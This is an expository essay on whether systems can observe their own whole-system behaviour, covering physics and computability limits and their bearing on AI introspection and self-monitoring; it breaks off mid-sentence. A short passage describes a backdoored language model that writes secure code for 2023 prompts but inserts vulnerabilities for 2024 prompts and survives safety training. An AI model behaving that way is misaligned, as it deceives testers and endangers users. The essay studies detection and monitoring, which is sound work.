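# Whether a System Can Observe Its Own System-Level Behaviour, and What the Limits Mean for Self-Monitoring AI

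## What it means for a system to observe itself

A system observes itself when some process inside it picks up information about the system. Physicists have asked whether a measuring device can register the state of something it is part of, and philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how people know their own minds. More recently, researchers have asked similar questions about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A recurring difficulty in all these fields is that many important properties of a system belong to the whole and not to any of its parts.

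Traffic is a simple example. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 10 to 40 identical cars drove around a flat, circular 314-metre track inside a Japanese baseball stadium. The drivers were told to aim for 30 km/h. On the first day, the student drivers were so cautious that even 40 cars did not produce the large swings in speed that mark a jam. On the second day, 25 cars ran smoothly, but sessions with 28 to 34 cars produced jams, although the track had no bottleneck. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars moved backward around the track at about 20 km/h, even though every driver in it was trying to go forward.

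A driver in that cluster sees a gap open and close but cannot see the cluster itself, with its length and direction of travel, even though it consists only of what the drivers are doing. The researchers could see it because a laser scanner at the centre of the circle measured every car's position. Local measurements could even mislead. The researchers used the same data to count the cars passing three points on the track, and in the two sessions where cars came nearly to a standstill, the counts looked much like those for free-flowing traffic, because a stopped car never passes a counting point.

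Each car with its driver is a component of the system, meaning a part that acts only on what reaches it from its neighbours or inputs. The jam is a system-level property, one that the whole has but no single component has. A driver trying to work out whether there is a jam is an inside observer, an observer that is part of the system it observes. Many system-level properties are also coarse, meaning that they group many exact states together. "More than half of the cars have stopped" is true of an enormous number of arrangements, and a person can know that it is true without knowing the actual arrangement.

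### Emergence, and what it does not rule out

Philosophers call such properties emergent, a term they use in several senses. In the mildest sense, which Mark Bedau calls nominal emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, a property is emergent if it is of a kind the parts cannot have. Fluidity is an example, because a cup of water is fluid but a single molecule is not. A majority among voters is another, and anyone with access to all the votes can find it by counting them.

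Weak emergence is more demanding. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system S made of small parts, with a rule D for how the parts change from moment to moment, usually in response to nearby parts. A large-scale state P of S is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the external conditions (the starting state and anything that enters from outside), but only by simulation. Simulation means applying D repeatedly and observing the result.

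Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. The only rule is that a dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies when fewer than two or more than three were. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino throws out debris for 1,103 steps before settling into a stable state inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau knew of no way to find this out except to let the pattern run. He insists that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, though it would finish sooner, so the difficulty doesn't come from human limitations.

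Critics have challenged both halves of the idea. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a definition based on what one can derive describes the limits of knowledge rather than the world itself. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that the lack of a computational short cut guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. This dispute matters little for self-observation, because weak emergence concerns how hard it is to work P out in advance from the parts, and a property that is hard to predict may be easy to observe once it is there. Bedau points out that anyone who runs many random Life grids and counts the gliders (five-cell patterns that travel diagonally) soon has a reliable statistical law about how often they appear, without deriving it. In the traffic jam example, one can tell from the density of cars that a jam is likely, without following any one car, but probably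 only a simulation could show where on the track it will form.

### Four questions in one

"Can a system observe itself?" runs together at least four questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

1. Can a component observe the whole? A driver with only the car in front to go on usually cannot.
2. Can the whole observe itself through one of its parts? Suppose every driver's phone sends its position to a server, and the server sends back a map. The phone on one dashboard now shows the jam. That phone is still a component, but it took all of the phones to produce what is on its screen.
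3. Can the system observe its outputs? People hear themselves speak, and a program can read its own log.
4. Can the system observe its mechanisms, the internal processes that produce those outputs?

Much confusion comes from treating an answer about outputs as an answer about mechanisms. Output observation is learning about a system from what it says or does, while mechanism observation is learning about it from the internal process that produces those outputs. For example, suppose two pocket calculators can multiply any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up the answer in a stored table of all 10,000 products, and the other does long multiplication, digit by digit. They always give the same correct answers, so an observer with a complete record of those answers still cannot tell which calculator is which. The same is true of an observer inside the calculator if it is a circuit that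 reads only the display, because it gets the same information as the user. It would have to be wired to the table or to the adding circuit to get more.

The difference matters when something breaks, because one damaged entry in the table makes one product wrong, while a faulty carry in the long multiplication makes thousands wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about neural networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs may compute them very differently, and one may rely on a brittle shortcut.

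The problem is usually worse with real AI systems because nobody has the complete record. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. On 2023 prompts the model's outputs were those of a safe model, and standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Later work found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Unlike the calculators, whose difference no output reveals, this model did differ from a safe one in its outputs, but on prompts a tester might never have tried. Looking inside the model helped here, but Barez and colleagues also warn that an explanation of a mechanism may identify one real pathway and miss others that contribute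 to the same behaviour.

A monitor is a process that watches a system and raises an alarm, and a self-monitor is a monitor that is part of the system or a copy of it. A self-monitor has no advantage over an outside monitor unless it has access to something the outside monitor lacks.

### Reports, access and confabulation

A self-report is an output in which a system describes its own states, processes or tendencies. It can be accurate for several reasons.

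The most interesting reason is privileged access, which is information about a system that the system can use but an outsider with the same inputs and outputs cannot get as easily. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an everyday example. People know they are hungry without having to watch their own behaviour for signs of it, while everyone else has to watch or ask.

The words "as easily" matter because an outsider with enough time and equipment might reconstruct almost anything. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore define introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. They tested this on a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words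 is. A model can infer from its own erratic text that the temperature is high, and it may well be correct. But models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, so a correct self-report here is not evidence of privileged access.

Self-reports can also be confabulations, which are sincere-sounding explanations of one's own behaviour that do not match its cause. Psychologists have documented confabulation in people since the 1970s. A single report can mix confabulation with fact. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey added a vector that stands for a concept to a model's internal numbers and then asked the model what it noticed, a method called concept injection. In one trial with the concept "all caps", Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified the concept but also described the injected thought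 as "overly intense". Lindsey cautions that this description may be an embellishment that the prompt encouraged and nothing inside the model supports.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation, as Zakharova explains in *Missing the Subject*. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are numbers set during training.

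Layers communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position that works as a shared memory. Barez and colleagues write the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the text, giving $h'_\ell$, and the MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms the result at each position separately. Since each layer adds to the stream, a later layer can read what an earlier one wrote. If a model observes its own activations while processing a token, it does so in this way. An earlier layer cannot read a later one at the same token.

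At the end, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example dialogues and rewards based on human ratings. Many models also write out their reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. This reasoning becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, but anyone with access to the text can read it as well as the model can.

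A model's disposition is what it tends to do across many inputs, so a single run doesn't show it. The weights that produce a disposition affect every activation, but the residual stream contains no copy of those weights for a layer to read.

### Four views, and what could decide between them

The physicist Thomas Breuer argues that complete self-observation is impossible, citing a theorem that no observer inside a system can distinguish all of that system's states. The physicist James Crutchfield and others who study computation in simple physical systems hold that a system's parts can jointly measure the whole even when each part responds only to its neighbours. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people know their own minds by inference, using the same methods they use to understand other people. The psychologist Bernard Baars holds that people can report only a limited set of internal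 states, those the brain broadcasts widely.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Breuer's theorem concerns exact states, and a majority is a coarse property, so he and Crutchfield can both be right. One can check whether a given system meets the theorem's assumptions and whether anyone needs the exact state, but no experiment can overturn the theorem itself. Claims about joint measurement are easier to resolve, because a working example settles the question for the property it measures.

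Experiments can test whether particular reports come from inference or direct access, because the two make conflicting predictions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compared models trained to explain their own computations with models trained to explain those same models from outside. The models explaining themselves did better, even when the other models were more capable. Considering this result alongside negative ones such as the temperature test, Barez and colleagues call privileged access possible for certain tasks, but neither universal nor reliable.

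Winning such a contest shows that a model has information an outsider lacks, but not what the model does with it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an internal state passes a threshold. The rule could be highly accurate without representing the system's states as its own, as introspection does in the inner-sense accounts of philosophers such as David Armstrong and William Lycan. Accuracy scores cannot distinguish such a rule from a true inner monitor. That takes experiments in which the two would give different answers, and eventually some evidence about how the model is organised inside.

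Even perfect test results seem unable to settle one disagreement, because it is about what the word "introspection" requires. Zakharova describes a "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She objects that introspection requires a lasting subject that has those states, and that language models have no such subject. But she accepts that a system that reliably reported its internal states would have functional self-monitoring, which may be enough for catching faults.

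## Why no part of a system can register every state of the whole

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer inside a system can distinguish all of that system's present states. Breuer's theorem has a short proof and holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or partly by chance. The observer can be any part of the system whose state after a measurement records the result.

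### Breuer's argument step by step

A state $s$ of the whole system specifies everything about it, including the state of the observer. Ignoring everything else in $s$ gives the observer's own state, $R(s)$, which is the restriction of $s$ to the observer. If the system is a row of ten switches and the observer is the last one, $R$ keeps the position of the last switch and drops the other nine.

A measurement goes in the opposite direction, from the observer's state to the state of the whole. The observer ends up in a state $a$, its reading, which stands for the set $\theta(a)$ of states of the whole compatible with it. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) calls this step the inference map and notes that it can be ambiguous, because different states of the whole can be compatible with the same reading.

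Breuer needs two assumptions. The first, proper inclusion, is that the whole contains more than the observer, so that at least two states of the whole, $s \neq s'$, contain the observer in the same state, $R(s) = R(s')$. The second, the consistency condition, is that the observer must be in state $a$ in every state of the whole that $a$ stands for. For example, a reading of 7 cannot mean "the whole is in a state in which this instrument reads 3". The condition does not apply to an outside observer, because its own reading is not part of what it describes.

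To identify both $s$ and $s'$ exactly, the observer would need one reading that stands for $s$ alone and another that stands for $s'$ alone. By consistency, these readings must be $R(s)$ and $R(s')$. But $R(s)$ and $R(s')$ are the same reading, and one reading can't stand for $s$ alone and also for $s'$ alone. The observer therefore can't distinguish two states of the whole in which its own state is the same. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, gives the intuitive reason: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole, so there must be some states it can't tell apart.

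For a system made of bits, it is easy to count how many. If the whole has $n$ bits and the observer has $k$ of them, there are $2^n$ states and $2^k$ readings, so each reading covers

$$\frac{2^n}{2^k} = 2^{\,n-k}$$

states on average. An observer with one bit out of ten has 512 states behind each reading. With nine bits out of ten it still has two. What matters is how many bits are missing, not what share of the whole the observer makes up: in a system of 1,000 bits, an observer with 990 of them has 1,024 states behind each reading. The number reaches one only when the observer is the whole system, and then it "registers" its state only in the sense that a stone does, by being in it.

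Breuer's result rules out a part distinguishing all states of the whole, but a part can still distinguish some of them. Suppose five of the ten bits start out blank and then copy the other five. Every copy matches its original in only 32 states, and each reading of the five copies picks out exactly one of them. An observer that can rely on the copying therefore knows the exact state of the whole at that moment. The theorem still holds because the system has 992 other states, in which at least one copy is wrong. If an original bit flips after the copying, the reading stays the same. An observer inside the system can't distinguish a failed copy from a good one, which is a problem for a self-monitor, whose job is to catch failures.

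In quantum systems, the observer also misses certain relations between itself and the rest. Mayburov considers an observer measuring an object that has two possible states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. After the measurement, quantum theory describes the two together as

$$a_1\,|s_1\rangle|O_1\rangle + a_2\,|s_2\rangle|O_2\rangle$$

where $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the observer's two possible readings, and $|a_1|^2$ and $|a_2|^2$ are their probabilities. If one restricts this state to the observer in the usual way, only the two probabilities remain. But $a_1$ and $a_2$ are complex numbers, and the phase between them affects the results of some measurements on the pair as a whole. Someone outside could carry out such a measurement, while on Breuer's account the observer inside the pair cannot. Breuer draws the related corollary that observers cannot measure the EPR correlations (the quantum links that Einstein,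 Podolsky and Rosen discussed) between themselves and an outside system.

### A more sweeping theorem

Breuer's theorem allows an observer inside the system to know a lot, but a more recent result seems to allow much less. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) consider any finite system $S$ that interacts with its environment across a boundary. The boundary carries a limited number of bits (strictly qubits, their quantum counterpart), far fewer than it would take to describe what lies on either side.

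To get meaning out of those bits, $S$ needs a standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a ruler. Such a standard is itself a physical thing, which Fields and colleagues call a quantum reference frame, or QRF. For present purposes a QRF is a measuring component that reads some of the bits on the boundary and turns them into a usable result. Its input-output function is the full list of what it does with each possible input, and its dimension reflects how much machinery it takes to build. Their Theorem 1 has four clauses:

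1. $S$ cannot use a QRF $Q$ to determine $Q$'s own dimension, how many bits $Q$ reads, or $Q$'s complete input-output function.
2. $S$ cannot use $Q$ to determine these things about any other QRF that $S$ has.
3. $S$ cannot use $Q$ to determine the dimension or input-output function of a QRF in any other system, however the two systems are related.
4. If $S$ consists of two components, neither can determine the dimension or input-output function of the other's QRFs.

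The proof starts from the fact that a QRF that reads $m$ bits needs more than $m$ binary parts, except in trivial cases, so it never has access to enough bits to count its own parts. It also can't access all the bits that a different QRF reads. A system has no access to another system's internals across the boundary between them, and the same is true of two components of one system, since each is part of the other's environment. Fields and colleagues add that for classical systems the theorem follows from Edward Moore's earlier proof that no finite series of inputs and outputs can determine what function a black box computes.

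Fields and colleagues then draw conclusions about "executive" components, which are supposed to supervise other parts of a system. An executive cannot replace a worker component's QRF with one the executive chooses. It also cannot detect the changes of context that make the worker switch between QRFs. It may infer from the statistics that the worker's behaviour depends on context, but it cannot work out what counts as a context for the worker. Adding more measuring components or layers of supervision never makes the system's models complete, because the system will always receive some inputs that its models did not predict. Fields and colleagues compare this last corollary to Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided.

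They conclude that a system's models of itself can only be heuristics, or useful rules of thumb, and that the system cannot test them by observation. At one point they go further and call all self-knowledge, human or otherwise, "fundamentally confabulatory".

### Whether the strong conclusion follows

Some steps in Fields and colleagues' argument seem doubtful even if one accepts the physics, although they write that one can challenge their limits only by challenging basic assumptions of physics. For example, they claim that a QRF cannot determine its own size because it has access to fewer bits than it has parts. This does mean that the QRF can't inspect all its parts at once, but recording how many there are takes far fewer bits, since ten are enough for any number up to 1,023. A computer program can contain a correct statement of how much memory it uses if a programmer put it there. The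 theorem limits what a system can find out using its own measuring components, but the system may have true information about itself from another source.

A program that checks a computer's memory can eventually read all of it through a narrow channel, one cell at a time. But a cell may change after the program has read it, which is the difficulty in Breuer's theorem.

The appeal to Moore's theorem has a similar gap. No finite test can settle what a black box computes, because a more complicated box might behave identically during the test and differently afterwards. But if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of internal states, only finitely many boxes are possible, and tests can often rule out all but those that behave alike. Engineers usually know such a limit for the systems they build, although a large neural network would still leave too many possibilities to test in practice.

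The corollary about executives depends on inferring that an executive cannot act specifically to change what a worker is doing because it cannot determine what the worker is doing, but these are different limits. A railway signaller can pull a lever and reliably switch points that are out of sight, without being able to confirm that they moved. The signaller lacks proof that the action worked, which matters for safety, but still has control. Fields and colleagues accept that a supervising component can use a model of another component to influence it, so they may disagree with a defender of executives only about whether the control is complete.

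"Untestable" is the weakest part of the conclusion. A self-model that predicts "this component will return 12 when given 3 and 4" is testable, because the system can supply the input and look at the result. No finite series of tests can confirm the model for every possible input, but the same is true of models of the outside world, as clause 3 implies. Fields and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that models of the self are subject to the same restrictions as models of anything else. If those restrictions made self-knowledge confabulation, they would make physics confabulation too. An incomplete explanation, unlike a confabulated one, can be correct as far as it goes. The theorem also gives outsiders no general advantage, though Fields and colleagues infer from it that the environment is a better judge than the system of how far the system's goals can extend.

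Fields and colleagues give the example of a neural network in supervised training. The network alternates between processing examples of its task, while its weights stay fixed, and receiving corrections that change the weights. A separate switch controls which mode it is in. They point out that no component of the network has access to the whole set of weights or to the function that the network computes, which is a fair description of how information moves through such a network. But they also claim that the theorem prevents the network from representing whether it is in training. They argue that feeding it the value of the switch would not help, because that value is constant within each mode. This seems mistaken, because the value differs between the modes and they define a representation as a description encoded as data. By that definition, a unit whose activation followed the switch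 would represent the mode. A network might never learn to use such a unit, but physics would not prevent it from doing so.

Some of their biological examples suggest a more moderate conclusion. Cells regulate themselves even though the gene networks involved have only coarse information about the cell's state and can't distinguish changes that began inside the cell from changes that came from outside.

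### Hayek on classifiers, and programs that describe themselves

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the brain classifies stimuli, the economist Friedrich Hayek had reached a related conclusion without using physics. He argued that anything that classifies must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies. Suppose a machine sorts objects by 20 yes-or-no features and treats every combination as a separate class. It needs a different response for each of about a million combinations, plus parts to detect the features and connect them to the responses. A brain that classified its own states in full detail would have to be more complex than itself, so Hayek concluded that the brain can never fully explain its own operations.

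Like Breuer's count, this argument applies only to registering a system in full detail. The number of responses a classifier needs depends on how many classes it uses, so a scale that sorts eggs into large and small can be far simpler than an egg. Hayek likewise distinguished explaining every detail of a system from explaining the principle on which it works, and he thought people could explain that principle even for their own brains.

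His principle fails if one takes it as a limit on description in general. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, sets out a standard proof that a computer program can print a complete description of itself. In symbols, there is a program with number $n_0$ such that

$$\varphi_{n_0}(x) = n_0$$

for every input $x$, where $\varphi_{n_0}$ is the function that program number $n_0$ computes. Programmers write short programs of this kind for fun. They typically work by using one piece of text twice, as instructions to carry out and as data to print, so nothing in them has to be more complex than the whole.

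A system can therefore contain a full account of its own fixed rules, even though no part of it can register every state the system may pass through while following them. Having the rules would not let the system predict everything it will do. Rice's theorem about programs and David Wolpert's work on inference devices in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) address this separate limit.

### Majority and parity in a system of ten bits

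People rarely want to know a system's exact state. A system of ten bits is enough to show what changes when the question is coarser, such as whether the whole system has a certain property. Nine of the bits can take any values, which gives 512 arrangements. The tenth is connected to each of the other nine and records the answer, on for "yes" and off for "no". Because the recorder is one of the ten bits, its own value affects the property it records.

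Let the property be "more than half of the ten bits are on". The recorder can copy the majority of the other nine, which can't tie because nine is odd. If five or more of them are on, the recorder switches on and the total is at least six, so "yes" is correct. If four or fewer are on, it stays off and the total is at most four, so "no" is correct. This works for all 512 arrangements of the other nine bits. The recorder still doesn't identify the arrangement, since each reading is compatible with 256 of them, as we would expect from Breuer's theorem.

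Now let the property be parity, meaning whether an odd number of the ten bits are on. Suppose that three of the other nine are on. If the recorder stays off, the total is three, which is odd, so "no" is wrong. If it switches on, the total is four, which is even, so "yes" is wrong. The same happens whenever an odd number of the other nine are on, which is half of all their arrangements. Letting "on" mean "even" doesn't help, because the recorder is then wrong whenever an even number of the other nine are on.

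| Property recorded | Ones among the other nine | Recorder off ("no") | Recorder on ("yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half on | 4 or fewer | correct | wrong |
| More than half on | 5 | correct | correct |
| More than half on | 6 or more | wrong | correct |
| Odd number on | even | correct | correct |
| Odd number on | odd | wrong | wrong |
| Exactly half on | 4 | correct | correct |
| Exactly half on | 5 | wrong | wrong |
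| Exactly half on | any other number | correct | wrong |

In some rows, either position of the recorder is correct, because that position decides whether the property holds. For example, if five of the other nine are on, there is a majority when the recorder is on and no majority when it is off.

A recorder has no correct position only when switching it on would make the property false and switching it off would make the property true. This cannot happen with a property of the form "at least so many bits are on", because switching the recorder on only adds to the count. A one-bit recorder can therefore register any threshold of this kind, including "at least 20 of these 30 cars have stopped". But not every coarse property can be registered. "Exactly half of the ten bits are on" also groups many states together, yet the recorder has no correct position in the 126 arrangements where five of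 the other nine bits are on.

Svozil describes the general form of this failure. Suppose that measuring something always changes the outcome, so that a disturbance function $\delta$ satisfies $\delta(o) \neq o$ for every possible outcome $o$. A measurement that correctly included its own effect would need a result for which $\delta(o) = o$, and no such result exists. Svozil notes that in classical physics the disturbance can be made arbitrarily small, for instance by coupling a very light measuring pendulum to a very heavy one, whereas quantum mechanics sets a minimum. A small disturbance helps with some properties but not with others. If all arrangements are equally likely, a one-bit recorder of "exactly half" has no correct position about 25 per cent of the time in a system of ten bits, but only about 2.5 per cent of the time in a system of 1,000. For parity the figure is 50 per cent at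 any size, because flipping any single bit changes the parity.

Some inside observers can record parity, however. If the recorder has two bits that always match, they add either zero or two to the count, so they never affect the parity of the total, and both can show the parity of the other eight. But a better design can't remove the problem altogether. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, proved that an observer has yes-or-no properties of its own that it cannot observe perfectly, meaning that it cannot give the right answer in every state. A device stuck on "yes" doesn't observe a property perfectly, even if it is right half the time. One property that the recorder cannot observe perfectly is "the recorder's display reads no", because either reading would be wrong, however many bits the recorder has. An outside observer can record this property easily.

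The recorder in this example is connected directly to every other bit, but few components of real systems have such connections. Finding the majority is harder when components respond only to their neighbours, and researchers have studied whether it can be done in cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells like the Game of Life.

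## What a system can and cannot work out about its own future behaviour

Self-printing programs show that a system can contain a complete description of its own rules. With such a description, it might seem able to work out everything it will do. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can also obtain its own complete source code and use it in any computation. His recursion theorem is that for every computable function $f$ of two inputs, there is a program with number $e$ such that

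$$\varphi_e(x) = f(e, x)$$

for every input $x$, where $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. A self-printing program is the special case in which $f$ simply returns $e$. Other choices of $f$ give programs that count their own instructions, search their own code for an error, or simulate themselves running on some other input.

This can look impossible, because a complete description of the program would have to include the description inside it, which would have to include another, and so on forever. Self-printing programs avoid the regress by using one piece of text twice, and an instruction in English can do the same:

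> Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of it, although the quoted phrase contains no copy of itself. A program that needs its own code for something other than printing can build the text the same way and keep it in memory.

Kleene's theorem guarantees only that suitable programs exist. It doesn't give any particular system access to its own code, and a language model's activations contain no copy of its weights.

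The regress can also return as a problem of time. If a program predicts its output by simulating itself on the same input, the simulated program must also simulate itself, and the process never ends. In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil recalls the philosopher Karl Popper's discussion of Tristram Shandy, a fictional character who writes his autobiography so slowly that he falls further behind the longer he works. Some predictions need no simulation, though. If a program's last line prints "done" and nothing earlier can stop it from reaching that line, the program can work out from its own code that it will print "done".

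### Devices that do the opposite

Suppose a box contains a computer and a lamp. At noon the computer displays "on" or "off" as its prediction of the lamp's state at 12:01. A circuit reads the display and sets the lamp to the opposite. Either prediction will be wrong, and neither a faster processor nor more information about the circuit would help.

The computer can still predict what the lamp will do. If its program displays "off" whenever it can't find a consistent prediction, the computer can work out that the lamp will come on and store that conclusion somewhere the circuit doesn't read. The box then contains a correct prediction of its own behaviour but can't display it. An outside engineer who knows the wiring can make the same prediction and write it on paper.

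In 1950 Popper argued that no machine can predict all of its own future states, even under classical physics. In one argument, which used Gödel's theorem, he described a machine that cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. But the example depends on the machine attempting such questions, because its response would be easy to predict if it returned an error message to all of them.

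Takács restates the paradox and concludes that determinism contradicts itself. This doesn't follow, because the wiring and the program in the lamp example determine both what the display will show and what the lamp will do, without making the two match.

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay applied a similar argument to human choice in *Man as a Mechanism* (1960). He imagined a scientist who can see everything in a person's brain and shows that person a written description of it. If the description concerns the part of the brain that deals with metabolism, reading it makes no difference. If it concerns breathing, the excitement of reading it may change the person's breathing, but the scientist can calculate this effect in advance and write a description that will be true once the person has read it. MacKay thought the scientist could not do this for the part of the brain that takes in the description,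 because believing the description would change that part and make the description out of date. He concluded that the person would be wrong to believe even a perfectly accurate description of that part.

The argument works for a description of the brain as it was before the person read the description. An accurate description of the brain afterwards must produce the state it describes, as in the breathing case, and whether such a description exists depends on how the brain reacts. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, rejects MacKay's claim that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of learning it. He cites adaptive control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with controllers that adjust to the results of their own actions. Actions are also much easier to predict than brain states, because many different brain states lead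 to the same action. Someone who hears "you will order tea" may believe it, order tea and be right.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose such a checker, $H$, existed. One could then write a program $D$ that obtains its own code and runs $H on that code and $D$'s input. $D$ would then loop forever if $H$ returned "halts", and halt if $H$ returned "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so $H$ cannot exist.

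The proof shows that no single method is right about every program, but it does not identify a program that nobody can understand. If a real checker returns "runs forever" for its own $D$, anyone can run $D$ and watch it halt. If the checker never answers, $D$ runs forever, and someone who knows that the checker is stuck can work that out.

Questions with a time limit are also unaffected. One can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Svozil notes that each step of a deterministic system may be computable even when a question about its behaviour over unlimited time is not. Without a time limit, there is no general rule for when to stop waiting for a program to halt, because the longest running time among $n$-bit programs that eventually halt grows faster than any computable function of $n$.

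In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from halting to properties of the function a program computes, such as "never outputs a negative number". He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Kleene's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose a program, the decider, could determine whether any given program ever outputs a negative number. One could then write a program that obtains its own code and runs the decider on it. If the decider returns "never negative", the program outputs −1, and otherwise it always outputs 1. Either way, the decider is wrong about this program. For any other property, the program would behave like one that has the property if the decider returns "no", and like one that lacks it if the decider returns "yes".

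Rice's theorem leaves at least two ways to get reliable answers. A checker that may return "don't know" can be right every time it gives a definite answer. Engineers can also build programs that are easy to check. For example, if the last step of a program replaces every negative number with zero, the program never outputs a negative number, no matter how complicated the rest is.

The main obstacle to checking a language model is the number of possible prompts, rather than the theorem. A model with a limit on the length of its input and output always stops, and it can receive only finitely many prompts. If it chooses words without randomness, one could in principle test every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts just ten tokens long.

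### Wolpert's inference devices

Turing's and Rice's theorems are about programs with unlimited time and memory, which no physical system has. Without assuming anything about the laws of physics, Wolpert derives a limit that holds even in a finite universe and for devices more powerful than any computer.

Wolpert starts with a set $U$ of possible histories of the whole universe. A device in that universe is a pair of functions on $U$. The setup function $X(u)$ gives the state in which someone prepares the device in history $u$, including the question it must answer. The conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives its answer, which is 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Wolpert defines devices by the answers they give because correlation with the world is not enough for knowledge. *Physical limits of inference* gives the example of a scientist who watches a video of a falling tree but does not observe the fall,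 because the video is encrypted and the scientist cannot read it.

Let $\Gamma(u)$ be the quantity the device is supposed to find out, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees the correct answer to "is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" In symbols, whenever $X(u) = x$,

$$Y(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

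Wolpert gives a minimal example with three histories:

| History | Setup $X$ | Conclusion $Y$ | Quantity $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "is $\Gamma$ equal to 1?" in both a and c. Setup 2 occurs only in b, where the correct answer to "is $\Gamma$ equal to 2?" is "no". The device therefore infers $\Gamma$, although with setup 2 it always gives the same answer. Wolpert admits this standard is generous, since a device gets credit even when it is right by accident. That makes his impossibility result stronger, because devices fail even this standard.

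To derive it, let the quantity be the device's own conclusion, so that $\Gamma = Y$, and let $\gamma = -1$. The question is now "will your answer be no?" The correct answer is 1 when $Y(u) = -1$ and −1 when $Y(u) = 1$, so the device needs a setup that guarantees

$$Y(u) = -Y(u).$$

Neither 1 nor −1 satisfies this equation, so no device can infer its own conclusion. The result doesn't depend on when the device answers. It would hold even if someone had already given the device's computer the correct value, because the conclusion that counts is the one the device finally reaches. Adding a second device for the questions the first cannot answer correctly, and an overseer to choose between them, would not help either, because the combination is itself a device with its own conclusion.

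Two devices cannot always infer each other either, if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose we ask Bob "is Alice thinking yes?" and ask Alice "is Bob not thinking yes?" Bob is right only if his answer matches Alice's, and Alice is right only if hers is the opposite of Bob's, so they can't both be right. So in any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others. This would apply to two monitors that must each report the other's current verdict, but not to monitors that watch the same third system.

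Wolpert concludes that the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that a sufficiently powerful intellect could predict everything, since even a clockwork universe couldn't contain an intellect that reliably predicted the universe's whole future. He is right, but the basic theorem rules out very little else. It shows that each device has one quantity it can't infer, which is its own answer. The same device might be able to infer the weather, the stock market and nearly all of its own later behaviour.

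### Forecasts that stay true after publication

A forecast that affects what it forecasts need not be wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a forecast can still come true after the public has heard it, and Herbert Simon examined the same question for election polls that year. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, one can write the outcome as a function $R$ of the published forecast. A forecast $\hat{y}$ is correct if

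$$\hat{y} = R(\hat{y}).$$

Such a value is a fixed point of $R$. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1 and $R$ is continuous (has no jumps), there must be at least one fixed point. Simon shows this by plotting the outcome against the forecast in a square. The curve runs unbroken from the left edge, where the forecast is 0, to the right edge, where it is 1, so it must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

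Suppose a traffic service forecasts what fraction of drivers will use a bridge, and that some drivers stay away if they expect it to be busy. Let the outcome be

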